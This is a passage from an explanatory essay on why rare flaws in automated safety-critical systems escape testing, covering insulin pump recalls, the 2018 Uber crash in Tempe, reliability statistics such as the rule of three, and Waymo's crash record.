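Insulin solution is about as dense as water, 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre. A half-metre height difference between the pump and the infusion site therefore creates a pressure difference of 1,000 × 9.81 × 0.5, or about 4,900 pascals. This pressure pushes insulin towards the body when the pump is above the site and works against delivery when the pump is below it.

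A motor in the pump pushes a plunger into a small reservoir of insulin. The plunger's movement alone would determine the dose if every part were rigid, but the seals and tubing flex slightly, which is probably how a change in pressure can move insulin without the motor. Medtronic advises users to keep the pump's position stable and to limit the time it spends above the infusion site. Keeping it stable would help if each change in height moves a small amount of insulin once, while limiting the time would help if insulin keeps flowing for as long as the pump is raised.

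Small volumes matter because insulin is concentrated. At the usual strength of 100 units per millilitre, one unit takes up a hundredth of a millilitre, about a fifth of a drop. If raising a pump released an extra half unit (an invented figure, since neither Medtronic nor the FDA gives one), an adult whose background dose is 1 unit an hour would get half an hour's insulin at once, while a small child on 0.1 units an hour would get five hours' worth. Medtronic's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION* (2026) warns that people who need low doses or are very sensitive to insulin may notice changes in their blood sugar.

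Medtronic limits the pump's height to 14 inches (35.5 cm) above the infusion site, which corresponds to a pressure of about 3.5 kPa. Everyday use may exceed this limit, such as when a woman stands with the pump in a breast pocket and the infusion site on her thigh, or when a parent picks up a child's pump to enter a meal dose.

The Paradigm line dates from the early 2000s, so people had been using pumps with this flaw for about two decades. Many of the affected pumps are much newer. The recall includes 95,704 770G pumps by the FDA's count, 453,144 780G pumps according to RegDataLab's *Z-1741-2026* (2026), and 60,880 630G pumps according to RegDataLab's *Z-1740-2026* (2026), about 610,000 in total for these three models. The flaw remained as Medtronic replaced one generation of pumps with the next, although years of use should reveal latent flaws and allow engineers to remove them.

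Medtronic had identified no complaints attributable to the problem by 9 February 2026. The company describes the effect as slight variability in delivery, while the FDA lists seizure, coma and death among the possible results. Both descriptions can be accurate if the effect is small for most users and occasionally dangerous for a few. The FDA put the recall in Class II, the middle of three categories, which covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that have only a remote chance of causing serious harm.

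The lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety because the pump's history does not record the error. Someone whose glucose fell too low would find a normal dose in the log and would probably blame exercise or a badly estimated meal. Medtronic could attribute her complaint to the flaw only if she connected the low glucose with where her pump had been an hour earlier. The insulin-cartridge fault in Medtronic's 670G was hard to trace for the same reason.

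A clinical trial could easily miss the flaw too. Participants mostly wear their pumps close to the site, and the main results are averages over weeks, which hide a single brief overdose. The automation also hides some of the error, since an algorithm that detects falling glucose will reduce the insulin it gives next. A laboratory test with the pump and the end of the tube on the same bench would not reveal the flaw.

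The physics is centuries old, and an engineer who thought of the problem could test for it in an afternoon by raising the pump half a metre and weighing what came out. A bigger trial would have cost far more and might still have missed the flaw, so the choice of test conditions was probably more of a problem than the amount of testing.

Medtronic's remedy is a new warning in the user guide. This should reduce how often people hold their pumps too high, but the pumps stay the same, so the risk remains for anyone who forgets the warning or never reads it.

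### Parts that work separately but not together

Some latent flaws exist only in a combination of products. Tandem Diabetes Care makes two insulin pumps, the t:slim X2 and the smaller Mobi, that can run software called Control-IQ+. The software adjusts the insulin and can deliver a correction bolus by itself, according to the company's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared*. The pumps take their glucose readings from separate sensors, such as Dexcom's G7.

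On 5 August 2025, Tandem began a recall because some versions of its insulin pump software could deliver an unexpected automatic bolus when paired with a Dexcom G7 glucose sensor. *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* (2025) lists versions 7.9.0.1 and 7.10.1 on the t:slim X2 and 7.9.0.1 on the Mobi, and names low blood glucose as the danger. The pump delivers automatic boluses without the user's approval, so she may learn of one only from the pump's display or from the fall in her glucose.

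The defect is in the pump software, but the recall applies only to pumps used with the G7 sensor. Testing the pump with another sensor, or the G7 alone, might not have revealed it. Two pumps, three sensors and four software versions make 24 combinations to test, and a fourth sensor adds eight more.

Another Control-IQ+ flaw occurred under narrower conditions. According to ItsRecalled, a website that republishes recall notices, the software misjudged the glucose trend if the sensor connection dropped out and the reading was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin. The FDA entry lists 85 affected units, with instructions for users to turn the automation off. Tandem apparently found this flaw while few people had the software, whereas the MiniMed flaw was found only after it had reached hundreds of thousands of pumps.

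Phones add another part that can fail. One version of Tandem's iPhone app kept crashing and restarting, and each restart increased Bluetooth traffic with the insulin pump. This drained the pump's battery, so the pump could shut down early. The software caused 224 injuries, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries*. Someone who tests only the app might consider a crash a minor nuisance.

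### When the protective stop is the hazard

Insulin pumps check for occlusions, or blockages in the insulin's path. Stopping makes sense when the blockage is real, because continued pumping would build up pressure and might release a large dose when the blockage cleared. But certain Tandem Mobi pumps raise an occlusion alarm when nothing is blocked. The pump then suspends delivery until the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes treatment, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which relays the agency's notice.

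Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026. *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall* (Ticong, 2026) gives the same figures and dates the FDA's notice to 25 November. The recall is Class I, the most serious category. It involves more than twice as many injuries as the first Omnipod recall, but neither count is adjusted for how much the pumps were used, so the Mobi is not necessarily more dangerous.

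Tandem is removing certain pumps and has sent new instructions to users of all the others. This leaves it unclear whether the false alarms come from the design or from how the company made some of the pumps, but stopping insulin delivery when the alarm occurs is part of the design. Pumps use only fast-acting insulin, so when delivery stops, the body has no slower-acting insulin in reserve. Someone who is awake can clear the alarm in moments, but someone who sleeps through it may get no insulin until morning.

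Even a good detector will produce many false alarms if it checks often for something rare. Suppose an insulin pump checks for a blockage with every five-minute dose and wrongly detects one once in 10,000 checks. At 288 checks a day, it will stop the insulin without reason about once every 35 days. If real blockages also occur about every 35 days, about half of all alarms will be false. A less sensitive detector would stop the insulin less often but miss more real blockages or detect them later.

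Other Tandem faults have also stopped insulin delivery. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports that software on more than 17,700 Mobi pumps could wrongly detect a motor failure and stop the insulin, and that the company knew of four serious injuries. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes faulty speaker wiring in the t:slim X2 that could also halt delivery. AHCA/NCAL's *FDA MedWatch Notice* reports 59 injuries from that fault. A pump can deliver insulin without a speaker, but it needs one to sound an alarm, which may be why the designers made the pump stop delivery.

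If engineers assume that stopping insulin delivery is the safe outcome, they will record false alarms in testing as a nuisance. But each false alarm interrupts treatment for a person who depends on the insulin, and the danger depends on how long the interruptions last and how often they happen.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and experimental driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

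The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
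| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted an object's movement from where it had been and what that type of object usually does. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would follow the lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. An unknown object had no usual behaviour, so the software treated it as stationary.

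At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the woman would have covered more than 5 metres between the second row of the table and the last. A simple record of her positions would have shown her approaching the SUV's lane, however the software classified her. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Even if the software had classified her correctly, it would not have assigned her the expected behaviour of crossing the road, although it might have predicted this from her speed if her classification had stayed the same.

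Uber had also limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the deceleration could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required more, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. Uber told investigators that it wanted to prevent violent braking after false alarms. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. If a crash was still unavoidable when the delay ended, the software sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gently, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

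That second of delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of collision, by a rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds. If it had started braking immediately, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph instead of 39. The SUV needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits, so it had to start braking roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. The deliberate delay therefore did less damage than the earlier failure to work out where she was going, which lasted more than four seconds.

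The combination was unusual, but its main element, a person crossing away from a crosswalk, was not. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such crossings, and the company's training course included them. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles if each trip was a full 11.2-mile loop, without a crash that exposed the flaw. Perhaps most people who crossed were never on a collision course, or attentive operators braked before the software had to.

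### Who had switched off the automatic braking

Uber's Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking. Uber's design switched both off automatically whenever its driving software was in control, which Volvo had made possible. The NTSB attributes the deactivation to Uber and finds that it removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Ngabonziza and colleagues are wrong to write that the NTSB report suggests that Uber's backup driver "did not configure" the vehicle for automatic emergency braking.

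The two companies had technical reasons for turning the Volvo system off. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for which of two conflicting commands to follow. After the crash, engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radar and added one. When testing resumed nine months later, the Volvo system stayed on.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on, using 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The system would probably have done worse on the road, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system was also designed to prevent or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and the SUV was travelling slightly faster than that until about a second before impact.

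The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before impact. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and finds that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

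It also lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as factors that contributed to the crash. The company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year, and in autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each vehicle from two people to one. The operator's attention was the only safeguard because the Volvo system was off and the software could not brake hard enough.

The 2026 paper also describes the reason for the software's error as not well understood, although the NTSB had explained it in 2019. By then, Uber had already changed the software. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and braked in an emergency even when braking could only make the collision less severe. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than 4 seconds before the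 original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

### Are these AI failures?

Most of these are arguably ordinary engineering faults. The MiniMed flaw involves fluid pressure and would affect a pump with no automation. The Omnipod fault was torn tubing. The unexpected bolus came from automated dosing software, but the recall describes a software defect and does not mention machine learning, and a program can predict glucose with fixed equations. The accounts of the Mobi alarms do not indicate a learned component either.

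The Uber crash is the only one of these cases that probably involved machine learning, since driving software normally learns to classify objects from examples. Even in that case, engineers wrote the rules that discarded the woman's earlier positions and delayed the braking, and they decided to switch off Volvo's system. Such software often changes how it classifies an object, but this need not be dangerous if the rest of the system can handle it.

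The objection is therefore largely right about where the faults came from, and these cases are poor evidence that AI itself produces unusually many latent flaws. They are still evidence about AI-enabled systems, because users depend on the whole system. Too much insulin has the same effect on a user whether the cause is a learned model, a coding error or a pump held too high.

Automation can also make an ordinary fault harder to notice. An algorithm that compensates for a pump's delivery errors hides some of them. People stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB calls the Uber operator's long distraction a typical effect of this complacency.

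The distinction matters much more when someone has to repair the fault. Once Uber's engineers had found the rule that discarded an object's history, they could change it and replay the crash to check the result. A classifier that fails to recognise a person pushing a bicycle has no single rule to correct. Engineers can retrain it with more examples, which should make the error less frequent but may not eliminate it. Retraining can also change how the classifier treats other objects, so engineers need to measure error rates again across many situations, including ones the old version handled well.

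## How much testing would be enough

Ngabonziza and colleagues list limited testing resources as the second cause of corner cases. The rarer the harm a system's makers want to rule out, the more testing the system needs. Statisticians can calculate the amount, and for rare harms it is usually more than anyone can do before release.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers run a system for n hours and see no harmful event. The true hazard rate λ may still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If events happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is exp(−λn). Testers usually take the highest believable rate to be the one at which this chance is only 5%:

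exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system runs for n hours without an event, the 95% upper bound on its event rate is 3/n per hour, which is known as the rule of three. A system with a higher rate would have produced at least one event in more than 95% of such tests. After 1,000 hours without an event, testers can claim with 95% confidence only that events happen less than once per 333 hours. To claim less than once per 1,000 hours, they need 3,000 hours without an event.

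If one failure occurs, the bound rises to 4.7/n, which lengthens the necessary test by more than half. The numerator also depends on the confidence level the testers want. With no failures, it is 4.6 for 99% confidence and 0.7 for 50%, a level that car makers sometimes accept for components.

The rule assumes that the system stays the same and that the test conditions match those of service.

### Deaths per mile

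*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Just to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, they would need to go 275 million miles without a death. This figure is 3 divided by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

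This is the minimum, and even a good car would probably fail the test. A car that was 20% safer than human drivers would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 9% chance of driving that far without one. Testers therefore have to accept that some deaths will happen, count them, and compare the total with the number human drivers would have caused over the same distance.

Random variation makes that comparison expensive. A count of events typically varies by about its square root, so a count of 100 could easily have been 90 or 110. If H is the human rate and λ the car's true rate, the miles needed to show that λ is lower are

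n = λ × (z / (H − λ))²,

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For a car that is 20% safer, this comes to about 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance and the car about 43, and a gap of 11 is just large enough to stand out from the variation. Even then, the test would recognise the better car only half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles.

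Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the driving needed to detect it, so small improvements take far more driving to detect. Showing that a car was 5% safer would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so detecting a change in their rates takes much less driving.

| What the testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
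|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all relied on the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without the bell curve. It matters little for a car that is 20% safer, where the counts are in the dozens, but it matters a lot for large improvements. For a car that is 90% safer, their bell-curve formula gives about 70 million miles. Human drivers would average only 0.76 deaths over that distance,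 so even zero deaths would not show that the car was safer. An exact calculation gives about 435 million miles with at most one death, and a car that is 90% safer would pass that test about nine times out of ten.

The death rate from human driving also changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved. Kalra and Paddock treat the rate as exactly known to keep their mileage estimates low. They conclude that developers cannot prove safety before release through test driving alone, and recommend also using simulation, scenario tests and pilot services.

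### Trials of medical devices

Trials of insulin systems measure exposure in person-years, the number of people multiplied by the time each one takes part. If 240 people use a system for three months, the trial covers 60 person-years. By the rule of three, a harm that never occurred in the trial could still occur as often as once per 20 person-years (3/60). At that rate, a person who used the system for 40 years would expect two such events, and 100,000 users would expect 5,000 a year.

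Counting dosing decisions instead of person-years gives the same bound per year of use, because sixty person-years contain about 6.3 million decisions and each year of use contains about 105,000.

Real trials are about this size. Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, tested Tandem's Control-IQ+ software for 13 weeks in 319 adults. About two-thirds of them used the automated system, for a total of roughly 53 person-years. The trial was meant to test whether the system improved average glucose, and it did. One person using the system had an episode of severe low glucose. With one event in 53 person-years, the true rate could be as high as one per 11 person-years.

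A trial of a few hundred people can be too small to show whether a system increases even a known and fairly common harm. In 2022, the Bionic Pancreas Research Group published a 13-week trial of the iLet, a system that asks users for a rough meal size instead of a carbohydrate count. The 219 people using it had 17.7 episodes of severe low glucose per 100 person-years, against 10.8 for the 107 who kept their usual treatment. That was about ten episodes against three, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. To show that a harm occurs less than once per 1,000 person-years, a three-month trial would need 12,000 people and no events.

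Developers usually validate stroke software on stored scans. When the FDA authorised Viz.ai's program for detecting blocked arteries in 2018, the company's evidence included a study of 300 scans, in which the program missed roughly one blockage in eight. If an unusual anatomy or a particular type of scanner was absent from those 300 scans, it could still account for up to 1% of scans in service. If the anatomy or scanner type appeared in ten scans and the program read them all correctly, its error rate on such scans could still be as high as about 26%.

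According to the National Academies, developers often train medical imaging systems on data from a university hospital, and the systems then make more errors at hospitals with different patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. More scans from the university hospital would reduce uncertainty only about how well the system works there.

Exposure becomes much larger after release. Zhou, Ren and Kouzel (2022), in *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, searched ten years of FDA records up to 2021 and found 44 insulin pump recalls covering 2.45 million products, along with 1.11 million reports of malfunctions, injuries or deaths. These reports can reveal problems that a 60-person-year trial would miss, but they cannot be used to calculate a hazard rate because nobody knows how many events went unreported or how many hours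 the pumps were in use. Zhou and colleagues add that the reports often contain too little information to establish a cause.

### The argument of 1993

Computer scientists made this general argument long before driverless cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked at flight software, where the usual target was one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on ten thousand running in parallel.

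Butler and Finelli also considered ways to avoid so much testing. Engineers can plot how failures become rarer as they fix faults, and extrapolate the trend, but the paper found that these growth models also need impractical amounts of testing to support a claim about extremely low failure rates. Another method is to have several teams write the same program separately, so that the other versions outvote any version that fails. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But experiments showed that separately written programs often fail on the same difficult inputs, and proving that they fail independently at such low rates would take as much testing as proving the original claim.

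Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine what someone believed before a test with what the test showed. They imagined an observer who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate and then watches a system run for t hours without failing. For that observer, the chance that it runs another s hours without failing is

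t / (t + s).

When s equals t, the chance is one half, so a pump that has worked for a year without failing has, on this evidence alone, only an even chance of working for another year. To be 99% confident that it will work for another year, an observer needs to have seen it work for 99 years without failing.

Both papers argue that testing cannot show in advance that software meets the reliability target, so confidence has to come partly from other evidence, such as the quality of the design and the analysis behind it. Neither argues that highly reliable software is impossible. Airliners have good safety records, and their software may well meet the target.

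The target for cars is much easier to meet. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times the rate allowed for flight software. A large fleet can drive that many hours in service. The difficulty Butler, Finelli, Littlewood and Strigini described still applies before a car is released, and to kinds of failure much rarer than fatal crashes as a whole.

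### Starting with evidence

Bayesian statistics also offer a way around the problem. If engineers have good reason to trust a system before a test begins, they need less testing to become confident. Suppose a new car either has a low rate of one death per billion miles or a high rate of one per 50 million. Engineers who have studied the design put the chance of the high rate at 10%. The car then drives 100 million miles without a death, which has a probability of 90% at the low rate and 14% at the high rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the rate is high falls to

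(0.10 × 0.135) / (0.10 × 0.135 + 0.90 × 0.905) = 1.6%.

A sceptic who put the initial chance at 50% would end at 13% after the same miles. More driving would bring the two estimates closer together, but the point of using prior evidence is to drive less. The shorter test is therefore only as reliable as the reasons for the initial 10%.

Those reasons could include years of service by an earlier version, tests of individual parts, or a mathematical proof about part of the software. All of them tend to be weakest on untested situations. An earlier version's record is evidence about the situations it encountered, and engineers assess a design against the hazards they have thought of. The example also assumes only two rates are possible. If a third, much higher rate arises only in conditions that the engineers did not consider and the 100 million miles did not include, the calculation cannot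 account for it.

### Accelerated testing

In their 2024 *Nature Communications* paper on the "curse of rarity", Liu and Feng argue that almost every mile of ordinary driving passes without danger and so adds almost nothing to an estimate of the crash rate. The safer the car, the more uneventful miles there are for each useful one. The same problem slows the training of driving software, because most of its data contain no examples of the dangerous situations it most needs to learn to handle.

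Accelerated testing makes the dangerous situations more common in simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x on real roads and q(x) the probability with which the simulator produces it. When a simulated run ends in a crash, the testers count it as p(x)/q(x) of a crash instead of a whole one. Over n runs, the estimated crash rate is

(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that crashed.

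Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close once per 100,000 encounters, and the driving software crashes in a tenth of those cases, so the true rate is one crash per million encounters. To measure that rate to within 20%, testers need about 96 crashes, which would take 96 million ordinary encounters. If a simulator produces the cut-in half the time, 2,000 runs contain about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Testers weight each crash by (1/100,000)/(1/2), or 1/50,000. Dividing the total weight, 100/50,000, by the 2,000 runs gives the same rate of one per million, with about 1/50,000 as many runs.

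Real traffic is harder, because danger develops over many small decisions by several drivers, and testers don't know beforehand which combinations lead to crashes. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to find these combinations. Their method removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins up the critical ones, so the drivers learn when a hostile manoeuvre is most revealing. The rest of the time, they drive like the people in recorded traffic. The team tested a real automated car on tracks among simulated vehicles and reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic.

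The researchers describe the results as unbiased, which is correct for the traffic in their model. If a kind of situation is missing from the model, the simulator never produces it, so there is no crash to weight. Suppose real roads also contain a second hazard, such as a flooded underpass, that causes one crash per million encounters. The true crash rate is then twice the estimate, and more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Errors in p(x) also bias the estimate. If dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common as the testers believe, the estimate of the crashes they cause will be a tenth of the true figure.

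Simulated vehicles on a real track also give the car's cameras and lidar nothing to detect, so these tests check the car's decisions more than its perception. The National Academies point out that developers often simulate rare dangers because real data are hard to collect, and that a system can then perform worse in reality than in the simulator.

Insulin researchers have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues connected two dosing algorithms to simulated patients and injected faults modelled on FDA recalls and injury reports. They generated 25 years of data for 20 patient profiles without endangering anyone. The equations that simulate the patients describe how insulin moves from under the skin into the blood, how it lowers glucose and how meals raise it. They don't include the height of the pump, and Medtronic's recall for that flaw came four years later. A general fault that delivers too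 much insulin might have imitated the effect of pump height, but nobody could have known how often to simulate it, because nobody was recording how often people hold a pump above the infusion site.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has produced the largest public record of this kind of system in service. Its Waymo Safety Impact page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. This is nearly the same distance as in RAND's first calculation. By the time its record had passed 170 million miles, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, about three times what Google's cars had driven in the six years before the RAND report.

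The crash data come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Waymo takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for ordinary vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then calculates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

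| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |

The comparison counts every crash in which a Waymo vehicle made contact, whoever caused it, unless the Waymo vehicle was parked. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

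These differences are too large to be chance. The smallest count in the table, three serious crashes, has a 95% range of about 0.6 to 8.8, and even the top of that range would be a reduction of at least 85% if the human estimate is right. But the count may be missing some serious crashes, because Waymo marks a case as unknown when it cannot get the police report in time.

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to show a reduction in deaths. As indirect evidence, it cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are good evidence of how the software handles mistakes that people make, but they cannot reveal a mistake that only driving software would make, because no human driver in Chandler had made it.

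### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study took driverless crashes from the federal reports, counting only those serious enough for the police to record, and human crashes from state databases. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The study is a preprint, and its data end in 2024. It is also not completely independent, since Waymo's page features a supportive quotation from IIHS's chief research officer under the heading of research partners.

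The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. Waymo's page shows a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. That figure is hard to compare with the 35% from IIHS, because IIHS included crashes without injuries and Waymo adjusted the human rate for the streets its cars use. Still, the gap shows that the choice of comparison can change a local result a lot.

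Police records miss about half of all crashes and a third of injuries, according to IIHS figures in AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Waymo adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers by assuming that 32% of these crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate, rather than 82% lower.

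Many Waymo cars are empty when they crash, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint on the federal reports, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car without passengers. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, compared with 66% of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. This weakens comparisons of crash severity, but it affects Waymo's overall result less, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by the same 82%.

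Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) criticises the average human driver as too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Waymo accepts that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable but does not know how many miles sober drivers travel. A study of insurance claims, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo, partly addresses the criticism by comparing Waymo with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

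There is little comparable evidence about other companies. Under Jang's stricter definition of driverless operation, 455 of the 456 crashes between 2021 and 2024 were Waymo's, and few operators publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

### What a good average shows about rare situations

Waymo's total includes every situation its cars encountered, tested or not. If rare situations were together causing many injuries, those injuries would be in the count. The untested situations on these streets therefore contributed, in total, no more than 183 injury crashes in 271 million miles. Testers can draw this conclusion without listing the situations or knowing how many there are, so it is a stronger result than any search for corner cases could give.

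The record also offers some evidence on whether untested situations are accumulating. Between the March and June editions of its figures, Waymo added about 51 million miles and about 27 injury crashes, compared with about 160 expected for human drivers over the same distance. The 83% reduction on these new miles is almost the same as before. If new dangers were arriving much faster than Waymo could deal with them, the crash rate should have risen. The estimate is rough because Waymo may have revised older data between editions, and three months is too short to reveal a slow change.

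But a total cannot show how the risk is divided among situations. Suppose 50 of the 183 injury crashes came from one kind of situation that ordinary drivers handle easily. The reduction would still be 82%, and someone would have to examine the individual crashes to find the problem. There is reason to expect some unevenness because, according to the National Academies, machine learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Errors will therefore rise if the rare cases become more common.

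Waymo's own figures vary by type of crash. Its vehicles had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than expected, 15 instead of about 404. They had only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. In most of these the Waymo was probably in front. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a similar pattern from the IIHS data, with a 91% lower rate of hitting the vehicle ahead and a 40% lower rate of being hit from behind. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had 13. These numbers are too small to tell whether Waymo does better in head-on crashes.

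The rule of three also applies to a kind of crash that has not happened yet. Having no such crashes in 271 million miles is consistent with a rate as high as one per 90 million miles. At its pace in the spring of 2026, the fleet could still have about two a year, and a fleet ten times the size could have about twenty. Even if each crash killed several people, the record so far would not show the risk.

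The result also applies only to the places and conditions that produced it. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The five cities get little or no snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon run cars without a human driver in Denver, where it snows every winter. Driving more miles in Phoenix does not lower the upper bound for snowy streets.

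Waymo also combines miles from many versions of its software, because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group. This is a reasonable way to measure the service's record so far, but all 271 million miles count as a test of the current version only if no update has made anything worse. If a new version had driven 10 million miles without a serious crash, then by the rule of three its rate could still be as high as 0.3 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.21. Anyone who claims that the new version is safer than this has to assume that it resembles the old ones, which is the kind of prior evidence that Littlewood and Strigini described.

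## What verification software cannot work out

Ngabonziza and colleagues name the computational limits of testing as the third cause. A simulated run covers one person, one starting glucose level and one meal. Zhou and colleagues' insulin testbed has 40 virtual patients, but glucose, appetite and insulin sensitivity vary continuously, so no number of runs can cover every combination. Verification tries to cover them all at once with a mathematical proof. To attempt one, engineers need a model of whatever the system controls, a range of starting conditions and a definition of what is safe.

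### A model of glucose and insulin

For insulin delivery, a common choice is the Bergman minimal model. It has three equations, each giving the rate at which one quantity changes:

dG/dt = −S × (G − B) − X × G + D

dX/dt = −p₂ × X + p₃ × (I − J)

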